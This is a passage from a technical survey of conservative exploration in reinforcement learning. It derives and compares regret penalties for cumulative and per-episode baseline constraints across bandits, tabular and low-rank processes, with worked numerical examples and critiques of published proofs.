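One of their experiments simulated the maintenance of a machine with several components, using 121 states, 4 actions and an α of only 0.001. The unconstrained algorithm UCRL2 learned faster than CUCRL2, but it violated the constraint 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns, while CUCRL2 never violated the constraint.

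### The first bound for episodes

Episodes remove most of these difficulties. If every episode starts in the same state, the baseline earns V₀ and adds κ to the budget per episode, as a default arm does per round. Garcelon and colleagues adapted UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for episodic processes, to this case.

Before each episode, the agent computes the optimistic policy and then a lower bound on that policy's value. Working backwards from the last step, it takes the average observed reward at each state, subtracts a bonus for uncertainty instead of adding one, and adds the estimated value of the next state. The agent adds this lower bound to those of its earlier exploratory policies and to V₀ for every baseline episode. If the total averages at least V₀ − κ per episode, it uses the optimistic policy.

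The resulting regret, up to constants and logarithms, is that of UCBVI plus

S²AH⁵Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)).

(The published bound lacks the factor Δ₀, but the proof bounds the number of baseline episodes, each of which loses Δ₀.) This is an additive penalty, so the main finding for bandits also holds here. But the factor S²AH⁵ is suspiciously large. With 10 states and 20 steps, it is 4,000 times the H³SA in the unconstrained rate.

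Part of the excess comes from how the agent measures its uncertainty. Garcelon and colleagues bound the total error in the estimated probabilities of all S next states, although the agent needs only the expected value of the next state. Their bound on the accumulated error over m exploratory episodes is about √(S²AH⁵m). The square of the coefficient of √m, about S²AH⁵, appears in the penalty.

### How much budget exploration needs

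Yang and colleagues do this calculation without relying on the details of any particular algorithm. Suppose an unconstrained algorithm has regret of at most C√m after m episodes, for every m. For tabular processes, which have finitely many states and actions and no assumed structure, the smallest possible C is about √(H³SA).

An episode with the optimal policy would add κ + Δ₀ to the budget, because that policy earns Δ₀ more than the baseline and the baseline earns κ more than the minimum. An exploratory episode adds this amount minus its own regret. After m exploratory episodes, exploration has therefore drained at most

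C√m − (κ + Δ₀)m

from the budget. The first term is larger at the start and the second is larger later on. With x = √m, the expression is the quadratic Cx − (κ + Δ₀)x², which peaks at x = C/(2(κ + Δ₀)). The largest possible drain is

B = C²/(4(κ + Δ₀)),

and it occurs after C²/(4(κ + Δ₀)²) exploratory episodes. Each baseline episode adds κ, so the agent needs B/κ of them, and each one loses Δ₀. The total loss is

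C²Δ₀/(4κ(κ + Δ₀)).

This is the price of the constraint. It does not contain T, except for any logarithms in C.

Suppose a process has 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. The baseline earns 10 and the best policy earns 14, so Δ₀ = 4. If the agent may lose a tenth of the baseline's value, κ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, C² is 320,000.

| Exploratory episodes | Regret, C√m | Credit, (κ + Δ₀)m | Drain on the budget |
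|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 24,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| 3,200 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 7,200 | 48,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| 12,800 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | −20,000 |

The agent needs a budget of 16,000. To build it, the agent runs 16,000 baseline episodes and gives up 64,000 units of reward. After 12,800 exploratory episodes, the gains from exploration have offset its losses, and the constraint no longer limits what the agent can do.

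If the best policy is much better than the baseline, exploration refills the budget sooner, so the agent needs fewer baseline episodes but loses more in each one. With κ = 1, increasing the baseline gap from 0.25 to 4 reduces the number of baseline episodes from 64,000 to 16,000 but raises the total loss from 16,000 to 64,000. The total loss keeps rising with the gap but never exceeds C²/(4κ).

A stricter constraint always increases the penalty. Halving κ roughly doubles the penalty when Δ₀ is much larger than κ, and roughly quadruples it when Δ₀ is much smaller than κ, because the agent then relies on κ both to build the budget and to refill it during exploration.

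Garcelon and colleagues also maximise an expression of this kind in their proof, with √(S²AH⁵) in place of C. Yang and colleagues add the observation that the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the algorithm, so any improvement to C for unconstrained learning also improves the penalty.

### The same calculation as a lower bound

The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose that for every learning algorithm and every t above some minimum, there is a process on which the algorithm has regret of at least ξ√t over t episodes. Domingues and colleagues prove this for tabular processes, with ξ = √(H³SA)/(48√6) and t at least HSA.

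Now take any algorithm that satisfies the conservative constraint. The proof has four steps:

1. Ignore the baseline episodes. The exploratory episodes that remain form a learning algorithm of their own, with no constraint.
2. Choose a process that is hard for this algorithm over t₀ = ξ²/(4(κ + Δ₀)²) episodes. Its regret over those episodes is at least ξ√t₀.
3. If the agent explores at least t₀ times, it drains at least ξ√t₀ − (κ + Δ₀)t₀ = ξ²/(4(κ + Δ₀)) from the budget. Since it never breaks the constraint, it must have played at least ξ²/(4κ(κ + Δ₀)) baseline episodes to cover the drain.
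4. If the agent explores fewer than t₀ times, almost the whole run consists of baseline episodes. When T is at least t₀ + ξ²/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), there are even more of them than in step 3.

Each baseline episode loses Δ₀, so the regret is at least ξ²Δ₀/(4κ(κ + Δ₀)). The ordinary lower bound of ξ√T still applies to a constrained agent, which gives

R(T) ≥ max{ξ√T, ξ²Δ₀/(4κ(κ + Δ₀))}

in the worst case. For bandits, this includes the K/κ bound of Wu and colleagues, whose hard cases all have Δ₀/(κ + Δ₀) above 0.9.

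The argument is short because it reuses hard cases from earlier work, so it is worth checking whether those cases meet its requirements.

The hard process in step 2 depends on t₀ and not on T. On this process, exploration loses 2(κ + Δ₀) per episode on average during the first t₀ episodes, which puts it κ + Δ₀ below the required minimum. Differences of this size are easy to detect over a much longer run, so this process does not also force regret of ξ√T when T is large. The two terms in the maximum come from different processes. This doesn't weaken the worst-case bound, but no single process has to force both amounts of regret.

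Yang and colleagues require T to be large but do not check that t₀ is large enough for the unconstrained lower bound to apply. For tabular processes, t₀ must be at least HSA. With the constant that Domingues and colleagues proved, this means κ + Δ₀ can be at most about H/235. In the example above, that limit is 0.085, but κ + Δ₀ is 5. The lower bound therefore establishes how the penalty scales when κ and Δ₀ are both small compared with H, but it does not show that the 64,000 units in the example are unavoidable.

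The proof also holds Δ₀ fixed while the process varies, although Δ₀ depends on the value of the best policy, which can differ between processes. This is valid for the hard cases of Domingues and colleagues because they differ only in which action is the good one. The best value is therefore always the same, and a baseline with value V⋆ − Δ₀ has the gap Δ₀ in every case. In the standard bandit proof that Yang and colleagues cite, the best arm has a different mean in different cases, so one baseline cannot have the same gap in all of them.

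### A baseline that teaches nothing

Step 1 also assumes that baseline episodes provide no information about the process. If they did, the learner would be better informed in the exploratory episodes, and the unconstrained lower bound would not apply to them. Yang and colleagues' model satisfies this assumption by definition, because an agent that chooses the baseline receives a fixed reward of V₀ and the episode ends immediately.

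An agent usually learns something from a real baseline. A robot that walks with its old gait, for example, still learns how its legs respond to the floor. But some processes do fit the simplification. Suppose the agent can choose a safe action at the first step that leads to a separate state, where it collects a steady reward until the end of the episode. If the baseline always takes this action, the agent learns nothing from it about the other states. Adding this state and action to a hard process barely changes its size, so the simplification doesn't affect the worst-case rate. But the penalty may be smaller for a baseline that visits useful states.

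The episodic algorithms also make little use of baseline data. Garcelon and colleagues' adaptation of UCBVI discards it, although their CUCRL2 keeps it.

In one setting, an agent learns nothing from playing an ordinary baseline. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies agents that show a user two items and learn only which one the user prefers. The natural way to play safe is to show the baseline item twice, but the user's choice between two identical items is random, so an agent that does this stops learning exactly when it is too uncertain to explore.

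Their solution works because the constraint depends only on the better item in each pair. Any pair that contains the baseline item is safe, so the agent can choose the other item for the information it provides. By their measure of uncertainty, this comparison is at least half as informative as the one the agent would otherwise have made. The penalty in their bound is additive and scales as 1/α². Deb and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound, so it is unclear how much the informative pairs reduce the penalty.

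### Saving first when the gap is known

To turn the budget calculation into an algorithm, Yang and colleagues begin with an agent that knows Δ₀. Since it also knows V₀, it knows how much the best policy earns but not what that policy is. The algorithm, Budget-Exploration, has two stages:

1. Play the baseline for about C²/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) episodes.
2. Run the unconstrained algorithm for the rest of the run, without any further safety checks.

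The first stage builds up more than the largest possible drain, so the constraint holds throughout. (Yang and colleagues use C² where the calculation above gives C²/4, which leaves some room for constants.) The regret is

R(T) = Õ(C√T + C²Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀))).

BudgetFirst has the same two stages, but its first stage lasts C√T/κ episodes, which makes its penalty multiplicative. In effect, it maximises C√m without subtracting (κ + Δ₀)m, so the maximum is at the end of the run.

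In the example, BudgetFirst would play the baseline for about 566,000 of a million episodes and lose almost 2.3 million units of reward. Over 100 million episodes, it would play the baseline for 5.7 million. A budget equal to the maximum drain takes 16,000 baseline episodes in both cases.

The agent can avoid the multiplicative penalty without knowing Δ₀. It can assume the worst case, Δ₀ = 0, and save C²/(4κ). That takes C²/(4κ²) baseline episodes, or 80,000 in the example, and loses 320,000 units of reward. This is five times what the agent would lose if it knew Δ₀, but it does not grow with T, so BudgetFirst's inefficiency does not come from saving first.

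A practical weakness of Budget-Exploration is that it always saves budget for the worst case. On an easy process, where the unconstrained algorithm finds a good policy quickly, most of the saved budget goes unused.

### Exploring as soon as the budget allows

The second algorithm of Yang and colleagues, Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration (LCBCE), works without Δ₀ and adjusts to the data. It resembles Conservative UCB but can use any unconstrained algorithm that also provides lower bounds on the values of its policies. Let N₀ be the number of baseline episodes so far and m the number of exploratory ones. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

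1. It asks the unconstrained algorithm for its next policy.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on the value of this policy and of each of the m exploratory policies it has already used, and adds them up. Call the total Λ.
3. It computes the pessimistic drain, (m + 1)(V₀ − κ) − Λ.
4. If κN₀ is at least as large as this drain, it uses the proposed policy and passes the results to the unconstrained algorithm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

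(The published pseudocode for step 4 has a different inequality, but the explanation and proof use this one.) The unconstrained algorithm gets no new data from a baseline episode, so it proposes the same policy again until the budget allows the agent to run it.

As in the proof for Conservative UCB, the test failed just before the last baseline episode, so κN₀ was smaller than the pessimistic drain. That drain consists of the true drain plus the total distance between the true values and their lower bounds. If the second part is also at most C√m, then, ignoring the small difference between m and m + 1,

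κN₀ < 2C√m − (κ + Δ₀)m ≤ C²/(κ + Δ₀).

Replacing C with 2C makes the maximum four times as large. LCBCE therefore needs at most four times the budget of an agent that knows the gap, and its regret has the same order as that of Budget-Exploration. In the example, the penalty rises from 64,000 to at most 256,000, which is less than the 320,000 lost by saving first with an assumed gap of 0. LCBCE can also stop playing the baseline early when exploration goes well.

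This approach depends on suitable lower bounds, but the published construction for Markov decision processes has a flaw. Yang and colleagues reverse the sign of the uncertainty bonus and take the action with the highest pessimistic value at every state. This gives a lower bound on the value of the best policy, but the agent needs a lower bound on the value of the policy it is about to use, which may be much worse. Garcelon and colleagues evaluate the correct policy, but with the looser error bounds that led to S²AH⁵.

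The agent can get a simpler lower bound from the rewards it has already received. Each episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so over m exploratory episodes, the sum of these totals differs from the sum of the policies' values by at most about H√m with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent can subtract this margin from the total it has received and count the next policy as worth 0. The margin is small enough for the proof because H is never larger than √(H³SA). With this change, LCBCE works with any unconstrained algorithm, including those that provide no lower bounds. GenCB also uses received rewards to track its budget.

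Both algorithms need a constraint on the running total. For per-episode constraints, Li and colleagues designed a different algorithm, StepMix.

### Four settings compared

Yang and colleagues apply their two theorems to four kinds of problem. In each of them, the penalty is the square of the unconstrained coefficient, multiplied by

W = Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)).

For linear bandits, F is the number of known features of each action. A low-rank Markov decision process extends the linear model to states. Its rewards and transition probabilities are linear in F known features of the state and action, so the number of states can be infinite. The table omits constants and logarithms.

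| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound of Yang and colleagues | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | √(AT) + A × W | √(AT) + A × W | √(AT) + A/κ (Wu and colleagues) |
| Linear bandits | F√T + F² × W | F√T + F² × W | F√T + F² × W (*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*) |
| Tabular processes | √(H³SAT) + H³SA × W | √(H³SAT) + H³SA × W | √(H³SAT) + H⁵S²A × W (Garcelon and colleagues) |
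| Low-rank processes | √(F²H³T) + F²H³ × W | √(F³H⁴T) + F³H⁴ × W | none |

For both kinds of bandit, the upper and lower bounds match. For ordinary bandits, the new upper bound improves on A/κ by the factor Δ₀/(κ + Δ₀). For linear bandits, the upper bound was already known, and the lower bound shows that it cannot be improved.

The bounds appear to match for tabular processes, but the algorithm that Yang and colleagues used does not quite satisfy their theorem, which requires regret of at most C√m from the first episode onwards because the largest drain occurs early. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the regret of UCBVI as about √(H³SAm) + S²AH³. Researchers usually omit the second term because it is negligible over a long run. But a constant D in the regret adds D to the largest possible drain. The agent needs up to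 D/κ more baseline episodes to cover it, which increases the penalty by up to DΔ₀/κ.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, S²AH³ is 3.2 million. The regret bound then allows the example agent to lose everything for about 250,000 episodes, and the necessary budget rises from 16,000 to more than 2 million. This problem does not arise in ordinary bandits. UCB also has an extra term of order A, but bandit rewards are at most 1, so the term never exceeds A/(κ + Δ₀), which the budget already covers.

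Hu and colleagues advise checking the assumptions of a conservative wrapper (a method that adds a safety constraint to an existing algorithm) before relying on its guarantee, and this general advice applies here.

Zhang and colleagues later closed this gap by modifying the Monotonic Value Propagation algorithm. They proved that its regret is at most the smaller of √(H³SAm) and Hm, up to logarithms, for every number of episodes, so there is no initial period in which regret is higher than the best possible rate. The main difficulty was that the agent estimates the transition probabilities and the values from the same data, so the errors are related. Earlier proofs handled this in ways that required a number of episodes growing with S³ or a high power of H. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the modified algorithm as optimal up to logarithms, with a lower bound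 that holds for any number of episodes.

Using this algorithm in Budget-Exploration gives the upper bound in the table. The algorithm also works in LCBCE if the agent tracks its budget from the rewards it receives. The penalty for tabular processes is therefore H³SA × W, up to constants and logarithms, whether or not the agent knows the gap. The lower bound holds for the small values of κ and Δ₀ described above.

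### Low-rank processes

For low-rank processes, the upper and lower bounds of Yang and colleagues differ. The lower bound uses a hard case from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which gives unconstrained regret of at least order √(F²H³T). The upper bound uses LSVI-UCB, an algorithm with regret of order √(F³H⁴T). The learning terms therefore differ by a factor of √(FH). The penalty depends on the square of the coefficient, so the penalties in the two bounds differ by a factor of FH, which is 200 with F = 10 features and H = 20 steps.

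Yang and colleagues noted that the gap already existed for unconstrained learning. They also mention ELEANOR, an algorithm with regret of order √(F²H⁴T). This regret would reduce the difference in the penalty to a factor of H, but ELEANOR is not computationally efficient.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, later closed the gap for long unconstrained runs with an efficient algorithm, LSVI-UCB++. It gives more weight to observations with less noise and updates its value estimates only rarely, which keeps the errors under control. Its regret is

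Õ(√(F²H³T) + F⁷H⁸).

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu et al., 2022) gives a similar result, with F⁹H⁶ as the extra term. He et al. found an error in its proof, and Hu et al. then repaired it using the rare updates of LSVI-UCB++.

These results match the lower bound for unconstrained learning when T is large, but they do not settle the conservative problem, because the constant term again enters the budget in full. With 10 features and 20 steps, F⁷H⁸ is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, while F³H⁴ is 1.6 × 10⁸. An agent that used LSVI-UCB++ from the start would have the best known learning term but a far larger penalty than one that used LSVI-UCB.

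The agent could avoid most of this by starting with LSVI-UCB and switching to LSVI-UCB++ later. LSVI-UCB needs the smaller budget and, once it has found good policies, earns more than the required minimum in most episodes. The agent can switch when this surplus is large enough to cover the early losses of LSVI-UCB++. The constant F⁷H⁸ then appears in the regret only once, as it does without a constraint, and the agent does not have to play the baseline to build up a surplus for it. The learning term matches the lower bound for very long runs, but the part of the penalty that comes from baseline episodes is still F³H⁴ × W, a factor of FH above the lower bound. To close this gap, an efficient algorithm would need regret close to √(F²H³m) from the first episodes, as Monotonic Value Propagation achieves for tabular processes.

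## Matching the baseline in every episode

A cumulative constraint lets good episodes offset bad ones. This is hard to defend when each episode treats a different patient, because good care for one patient does not make up for poor care for the next. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tests an algorithm on sepsis and HIV treatment tasks. The algorithm follows an optimistic policy but overrides it when an episode's performance might fall too far below that of a conservative policy, which it keeps re-estimating from the data.

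The per-episode constraint V(πₜ) ≥ V₀ − κ lets the agent fall short of the baseline by up to κ in every episode, but the agent can't carry unused allowance into later episodes. It therefore can't accumulate enough to try an untested policy in full, so it has to mix small amounts of that policy into the baseline. Li and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, StepMix and EpsMix, and both have an additive regret penalty.

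### StepMix

Write γ = V₀ − κ for the minimum value that each episode's policy must have. StepMix needs to know γ and the baseline policy, but not V₀. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from all earlier episodes, including those in which it ran the baseline.
2. It computes an optimistic policy, working backwards from the last step.
3. It forms H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
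4. It computes a lower confidence bound λₕ on the value of each candidate.
5. It finds the smallest h for which λₕ is at least γ. If h = 0, it runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it mixes candidate h with candidate h − 1, which just failed the test.

The two neighbours differ only at step h, where candidate h takes the baseline's action and candidate h − 1 takes the optimistic one. At that step, the agent takes the optimistic action with probability

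q = (λₕ − γ)/(λₕ − λₕ₋₁).

This choice makes the lower bound of the mixture, (1 − q)λₕ + qλₕ₋₁, equal to γ. Suppose episodes have 20 steps, the baseline earns 10 and κ = 1, so γ = 9. If λ₁₂ = 9.3 and λ₁₁ = 8.1, then q = 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The agent follows the baseline for 11 steps, takes the optimistic action at step 12 with probability 1/4, and follows the optimistic policy from step 13 on.

The mixture's value is the weighted average of the two candidates' values because the agent tosses only one coin. If the candidates differed at two steps and the agent tossed a coin at each, it could take the baseline's action at one step and the optimistic action at the other, and neither lower bound would apply to that combination.

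Following the baseline first limits how much reward the agent can lose. The agent earns at most 1 per step, so it loses at most j by following an untested policy for the last j steps. As it learns about the later steps, the lower bounds rise and it can switch to the optimistic policy earlier in the episode.

The lower bounds must hold for the policy the agent is about to run, not just for the best one. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate each candidate policy, and subtract more for uncertainty in the lower bound than they add in the upper one. Both adjustments depend on how much the estimated value varies between possible next states, so the bounds are narrow where the next state has little effect on that value.

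The candidates depend on the same data as the estimated transition probabilities, so their errors are related. To deal with this, the proof compares each candidate with a fixed policy that follows the baseline for h steps and then acts optimally. There are only H + 1 such policies, and none of them depends on the data. As a result, the leading term of the regret contains S, the number of states, rather than S².

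### EpsMix

EpsMix computes lower bounds only for the optimistic policy and the baseline, without the intermediate candidates. If the optimistic policy fails the test and the baseline passes, the agent picks one of the two at random at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. It sets the probabilities so that the weighted average of the two lower bounds is γ. For example, if γ = 9 and the lower bounds are 9.8 for the baseline and 1.8 for the optimistic policy, the agent runs the optimistic policy with probability 0.1, since 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 9.

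The constraint then holds before the coin toss but not necessarily after it. In one episode out of ten, the agent knowingly runs a policy whose expected reward might be as low as 1.8. This matters to a patient whose treatment depends on the coin, though not to a manager who looks only at averages.

Li and colleagues regard StepMix as the more cautious algorithm for this reason, but the difference is one of degree. StepMix's two candidates differ only at step h, so tossing the coin at step h has the same effect as tossing it at the start and running one candidate throughout. If the coin selects candidate h − 1, the expected reward of that episode can also be below γ. But both candidates follow the baseline for the first h − 1 steps, so less reward is at risk.

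### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, both algorithms satisfy the constraint in every episode and have regret of at most

Õ(√(H³SAT) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ)).

The first term is the best possible rate for unconstrained learning. The second is a constant that also appears in the unconstrained case. The third is the penalty, which does not grow with T except through logarithmic factors.

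The proof counts the episodes in which the agent runs anything other than the pure optimistic policy. In each of these N episodes, the policy it runs has a lower bound of at most V₀ − κ. If the agent acted optimally wherever it departs from the baseline, the same mixture would earn at least V₀. The uncertainty about the policy is therefore at least κ. But running a policy also reduces the uncertainty about it, and over N episodes the uncertainties add up to at most C√N + D, where C is about √(H³SA) and D about H³S²A. It follows that

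κN ≤ C√N + D,

so N is at most of order C²/κ² + D/κ, which is H³SA(1/κ² + S/κ). After that many episodes, the agent has no further need of the baseline. Multiplying N by the baseline gap Δ₀ gives the penalty, and the learning terms cover the remaining losses.

The argument works only because the mixed episodes produce useful data. In the cumulative setting, an agent could discard the data from its baseline episodes and learn from the exploratory ones. Here, the agent learns from episodes in which it partly or mostly follows the baseline, and the coin tosses ensure that it keeps visiting the states it is uncertain about.

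The bound describes how N scales but not how large it is. Its full version multiplies 1/κ² by 4,608e²⁶, or about 9 × 10¹⁴. When the minimum γ is 0, the optimistic policy always passes the test because no lower bound can be negative, so the penalty disappears.

### Comparison with the cumulative penalty

A per-episode constraint is stricter than a cumulative one with the same κ, so the lower bound of Yang and colleagues also applies here. Its penalty is H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). Li and colleagues state that their own penalty matches this up to a constant, but the term with 1/κ² is larger by a factor of

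(κ + Δ₀)/κ = 1 + Δ₀/κ.

This constant factor is small only if the baseline gap is not much larger than the tolerated shortfall. If the baseline earns half as much as the best policy and the agent may lose 1% of the baseline's value, the factor is 101.

The comparison also leaves out the S/κ term, which appears in the theorem but not in Li and colleagues' table comparing their result with earlier ones. This term is larger than the 1/κ² term whenever κ is above 1/S. For the process with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, κ = 1 and Δ₀ = 4, the lower-bound formula without its constants gives a penalty of 256,000. The 1/κ² term gives 1.28 million and the S/κ term gives 12.8 million. The learning term √(H³SAT) exceeds the sum of these two terms only after about 620 million episodes.

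At least for EpsMix, the factor 1 + Δ₀/κ comes from the proof and not from the constraint. Suppose the agent knows V₀, as most work on conservative constraints assumes. Whenever the optimistic policy's lower bound λ is below γ, the agent runs that policy with probability q and the baseline otherwise, with q chosen so that

q(V₀ − λ) = κ.

Over the N episodes in which it does this, let m be the expected number of optimistic runs and N₀ the expected number of baseline runs. Adding up the equation over all N episodes gives κN on the right. On the left, V₀ is V⋆ − Δ₀, so the sum is the total of q(V⋆ − λ) minus Δ₀m. The first part measures the uncertainty about the policies that the agent explores, and is at most C√m if the constant D is ignored. Since N = N₀ + m,

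κN₀ ≤ C√m − (κ + Δ₀)m.

The right side is the same expression as the largest drain on a cumulative budget, so its maximum is also C²/(4(κ + Δ₀)). The agent therefore needs at most C²/(4κ(κ + Δ₀)) baseline episodes, or 16,000 in the example, whether it saves a budget or tosses a coin. The published proof replaces V₀ with a larger quantity at this step, which loses the term Δ₀m.

The coin works as well as the budget because it lets the agent use its whole allowance in every episode. With V₀ = 10 and κ = 1, an agent with a budget runs nine baseline episodes and then one policy that might earn nothing. An agent with a coin runs such a policy with probability 1/10 in every episode, so both explore at the same average rate. If the agent does not know V₀, it can first estimate V₀ to within a fraction of κ in about H²/κ² baseline episodes, or 400 in the example.

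The improved calculation does not extend directly to StepMix, because StepMix's candidate policies follow the baseline for part of the episode. Even if they act optimally afterwards, their value may be much lower than V⋆.

The constant D still adds a penalty of DΔ₀/κ, the term with S/κ. Under a cumulative constraint, the agent can avoid this term by using Zhang and colleagues' algorithm and tracking its budget from the rewards it has received. That approach fails under a per-episode constraint because the agent has to certify the next policy before running it, and past rewards show only what earlier policies earned in total. Whether a different algorithm could remove the term is an open question.

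### Experiments

Li and colleagues first tested both algorithms on randomly generated processes with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps. They drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities uniformly from all possible distributions. The baseline chose actions at random but favoured those with high optimal values, with a parameter η controlling how strongly it favoured them. They ran ten trials and compared the results with those of BPI-UCBVI, an unconstrained algorithm with the best possible regret rate.

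All three algorithms reached the optimal policy. StepMix and EpsMix never violated the constraint, whereas BPI-UCBVI violated it in early episodes. The two safe algorithms followed the baseline at first and then moved away from it, EpsMix slightly faster than StepMix. Raising the minimum γ delayed both safe algorithms, and a better baseline improved performance throughout.

These processes are easy for a conservative agent because the baseline tries every action with some probability and almost every state can follow any other. Even episodes that use only the baseline therefore provide data about the whole process. By contrast, the lower bound relies on a baseline that gives the agent no new information. The experiment confirms that the algorithms are safe and learn, but it does not test how the penalty depends on κ or Δ₀.

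The second experiment also ran ten trials, using 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, with the same transition probabilities at every step. It compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP, two algorithms for general cost constraints. For DOPE and OptPess-LP, Li and colleagues expressed the conservative constraint as an equivalent cost limit.

All four algorithms began with the baseline, and none violated the constraint. DOPE was the first to explore, but its regret was much higher than that of StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. DOPE and OptPess-LP can handle any cost, but these results show that they are inefficient on conservative problems, where the cost is the reward itself. The results don't show whether a better algorithm could do as well as StepMix and EpsMix when the cost is separate from the reward.

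### A baseline learned from stored data

An organisation may have records of its past actions but no written policy to give the agent. Li and colleagues therefore study an agent that receives stored episodes from an unknown but safe behaviour policy. The agent first extracts a policy from the data using VI-LCB, a pessimistic offline algorithm, and then uses that policy as the baseline in StepMix or EpsMix.

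With enough data, the extracted policy's value is at most κ/2 below the behaviour policy's, where κ is now the distance between the behaviour policy's value and γ. The agent's tolerated shortfall is then at least κ/2 instead of κ, and the bound allows for a baseline gap of up to Δ₀ + κ/2. The regret bound keeps its form, but its 1/κ² term becomes at least four times as large.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires H⁵SA/κ² stored episodes, or 128 million in the example with 20 steps. This is H² times the leading term in the number of mixed episodes StepMix needs, so the theorem requires far more data to find a safe starting point than to learn from it.

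In the experiments, much less data was enough than the theorem requires. Learning the baseline made little difference to performance with 5,000 episodes from one behaviour policy and 8,000 from a better one, and γ = 2.2 out of a possible 3. The shortfall κ is at most 0.8 here, so if the process is the same size as in the first experiment, H⁵SA/κ² is above 9,000 even before the theorem's constants.

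### Safety in every round of a linear bandit

Researchers have also studied constraints of this kind in linear bandits, again with F known features per action. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward of the chosen action to be at least 1 − α times that of the baseline action in every round. Each round has only one action, so the agent cannot switch policies partway through. If the actions form a convex set, it can take a weighted average of two actions instead of choosing between them at random.

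Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use such a blend for a network of agents that exchange results with their neighbours. Early in the run, the agents play

(1 − q) × baseline action + q × random direction,

with q small enough that the blend is safe whatever the random direction turns out to be. They stop once they have explored every direction enough to be certain that the best action is safe. This happens after a limited number of rounds because the best action earns κ + Δ₀ more than the minimum, so the agents only have to reduce their uncertainty to about that level. From then on, they play the most promising action that passes the safety test.

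The penalty is again additive, but the bound is larger than for a cumulative constraint. The number of blended actions is at most of order F²/(κ²(κ + Δ₀)²), up to logarithms, compared with F²/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) baseline rounds for the cumulative constraint. When κ = Δ₀ = 0.1, the first expression is 50 times the second.

Part of the increase comes from the stronger form of safety. A blend moves the action only a fraction q of the way towards the new direction, so the effect on the reward is q times as large and the agent needs about 1/q² rounds to measure it. If the agent instead tossed a coin and took the new direction with probability q, it would need only about 1/q rounds. Since q is proportional to κ, keeping each action safe, rather than the average over a coin toss, multiplies the bound by about 1/κ. Afsharrad and colleagues do not prove a lower bound, so a better algorithm might avoid this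 factor.

They also state that the cost of safety falls in proportion to the number of agents, because averaging over more agents reduces the noise. Their lemma does not fully support this, because some of its terms do not depend on the number of agents. The cost therefore levels off as the network grows.

In simulations with 2 features, 100 fully connected agents and 20,000 rounds, Afsharrad and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.4 and averaged over 50 runs. With a smaller α, the agents played blended actions for longer and had higher regret, as expected from the bound. They did not include an unconstrained algorithm, so the results don't show how much of the regret is due to the constraint.

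*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) uses the same blend to learn many related tasks at once. If M tasks share a representation with r features, their regret over T rounds is of order √(rMT) × √(q² − q + 1). The second factor lies between 0.87 and 1, so the choice of q has almost no effect on the rate. But the result assumes that the features of the agents' actions are independent and normally distributed, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase, when the agents choose actions based on what they have learned.

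For constraints that apply at every step of an episode, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves a regret lower bound of order max{FH√T, H/Δ_c²}, up to logarithms, where Δ_c is a safety parameter. Δ_c appears only in the term that does not grow with T. This is consistent with an additive penalty, but proving that the penalty is additive would require an algorithm whose regret matches the bound.

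### Returning to the baseline during an episode

StepMix starts with the baseline and explores later in the episode. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), reverses this order. It limits a separate cost and uses a cautious policy from a simulator or stored data as its baseline. The agent starts each episode with an exploratory policy and tracks the cost so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost of taking that action and then following the baseline. If the total reaches the limit, it switches to the baseline.

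This lets the agent respond to what has happened in the episode, whereas StepMix fixes its mixture in advance. The agent plans in a learned model where an episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's remaining reward. It learns to avoid situations that trigger the baseline when it can safely get more reward without it. Assuming that the best safe policy stays strictly below the cost limit, Wendl and colleagues prove that regret grows as √T, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the process is to learn.

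In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout learning and did at least as well as every other algorithm that satisfied it. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three obstacles, it earned about twice as much reward as its baseline after training, again without exceeding the limit. These comparisons measure improvement over the baseline and do not include an unconstrained agent, so they do not show how much regret safety adds.

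## Limits on a separate cost: why the regret is multiplied

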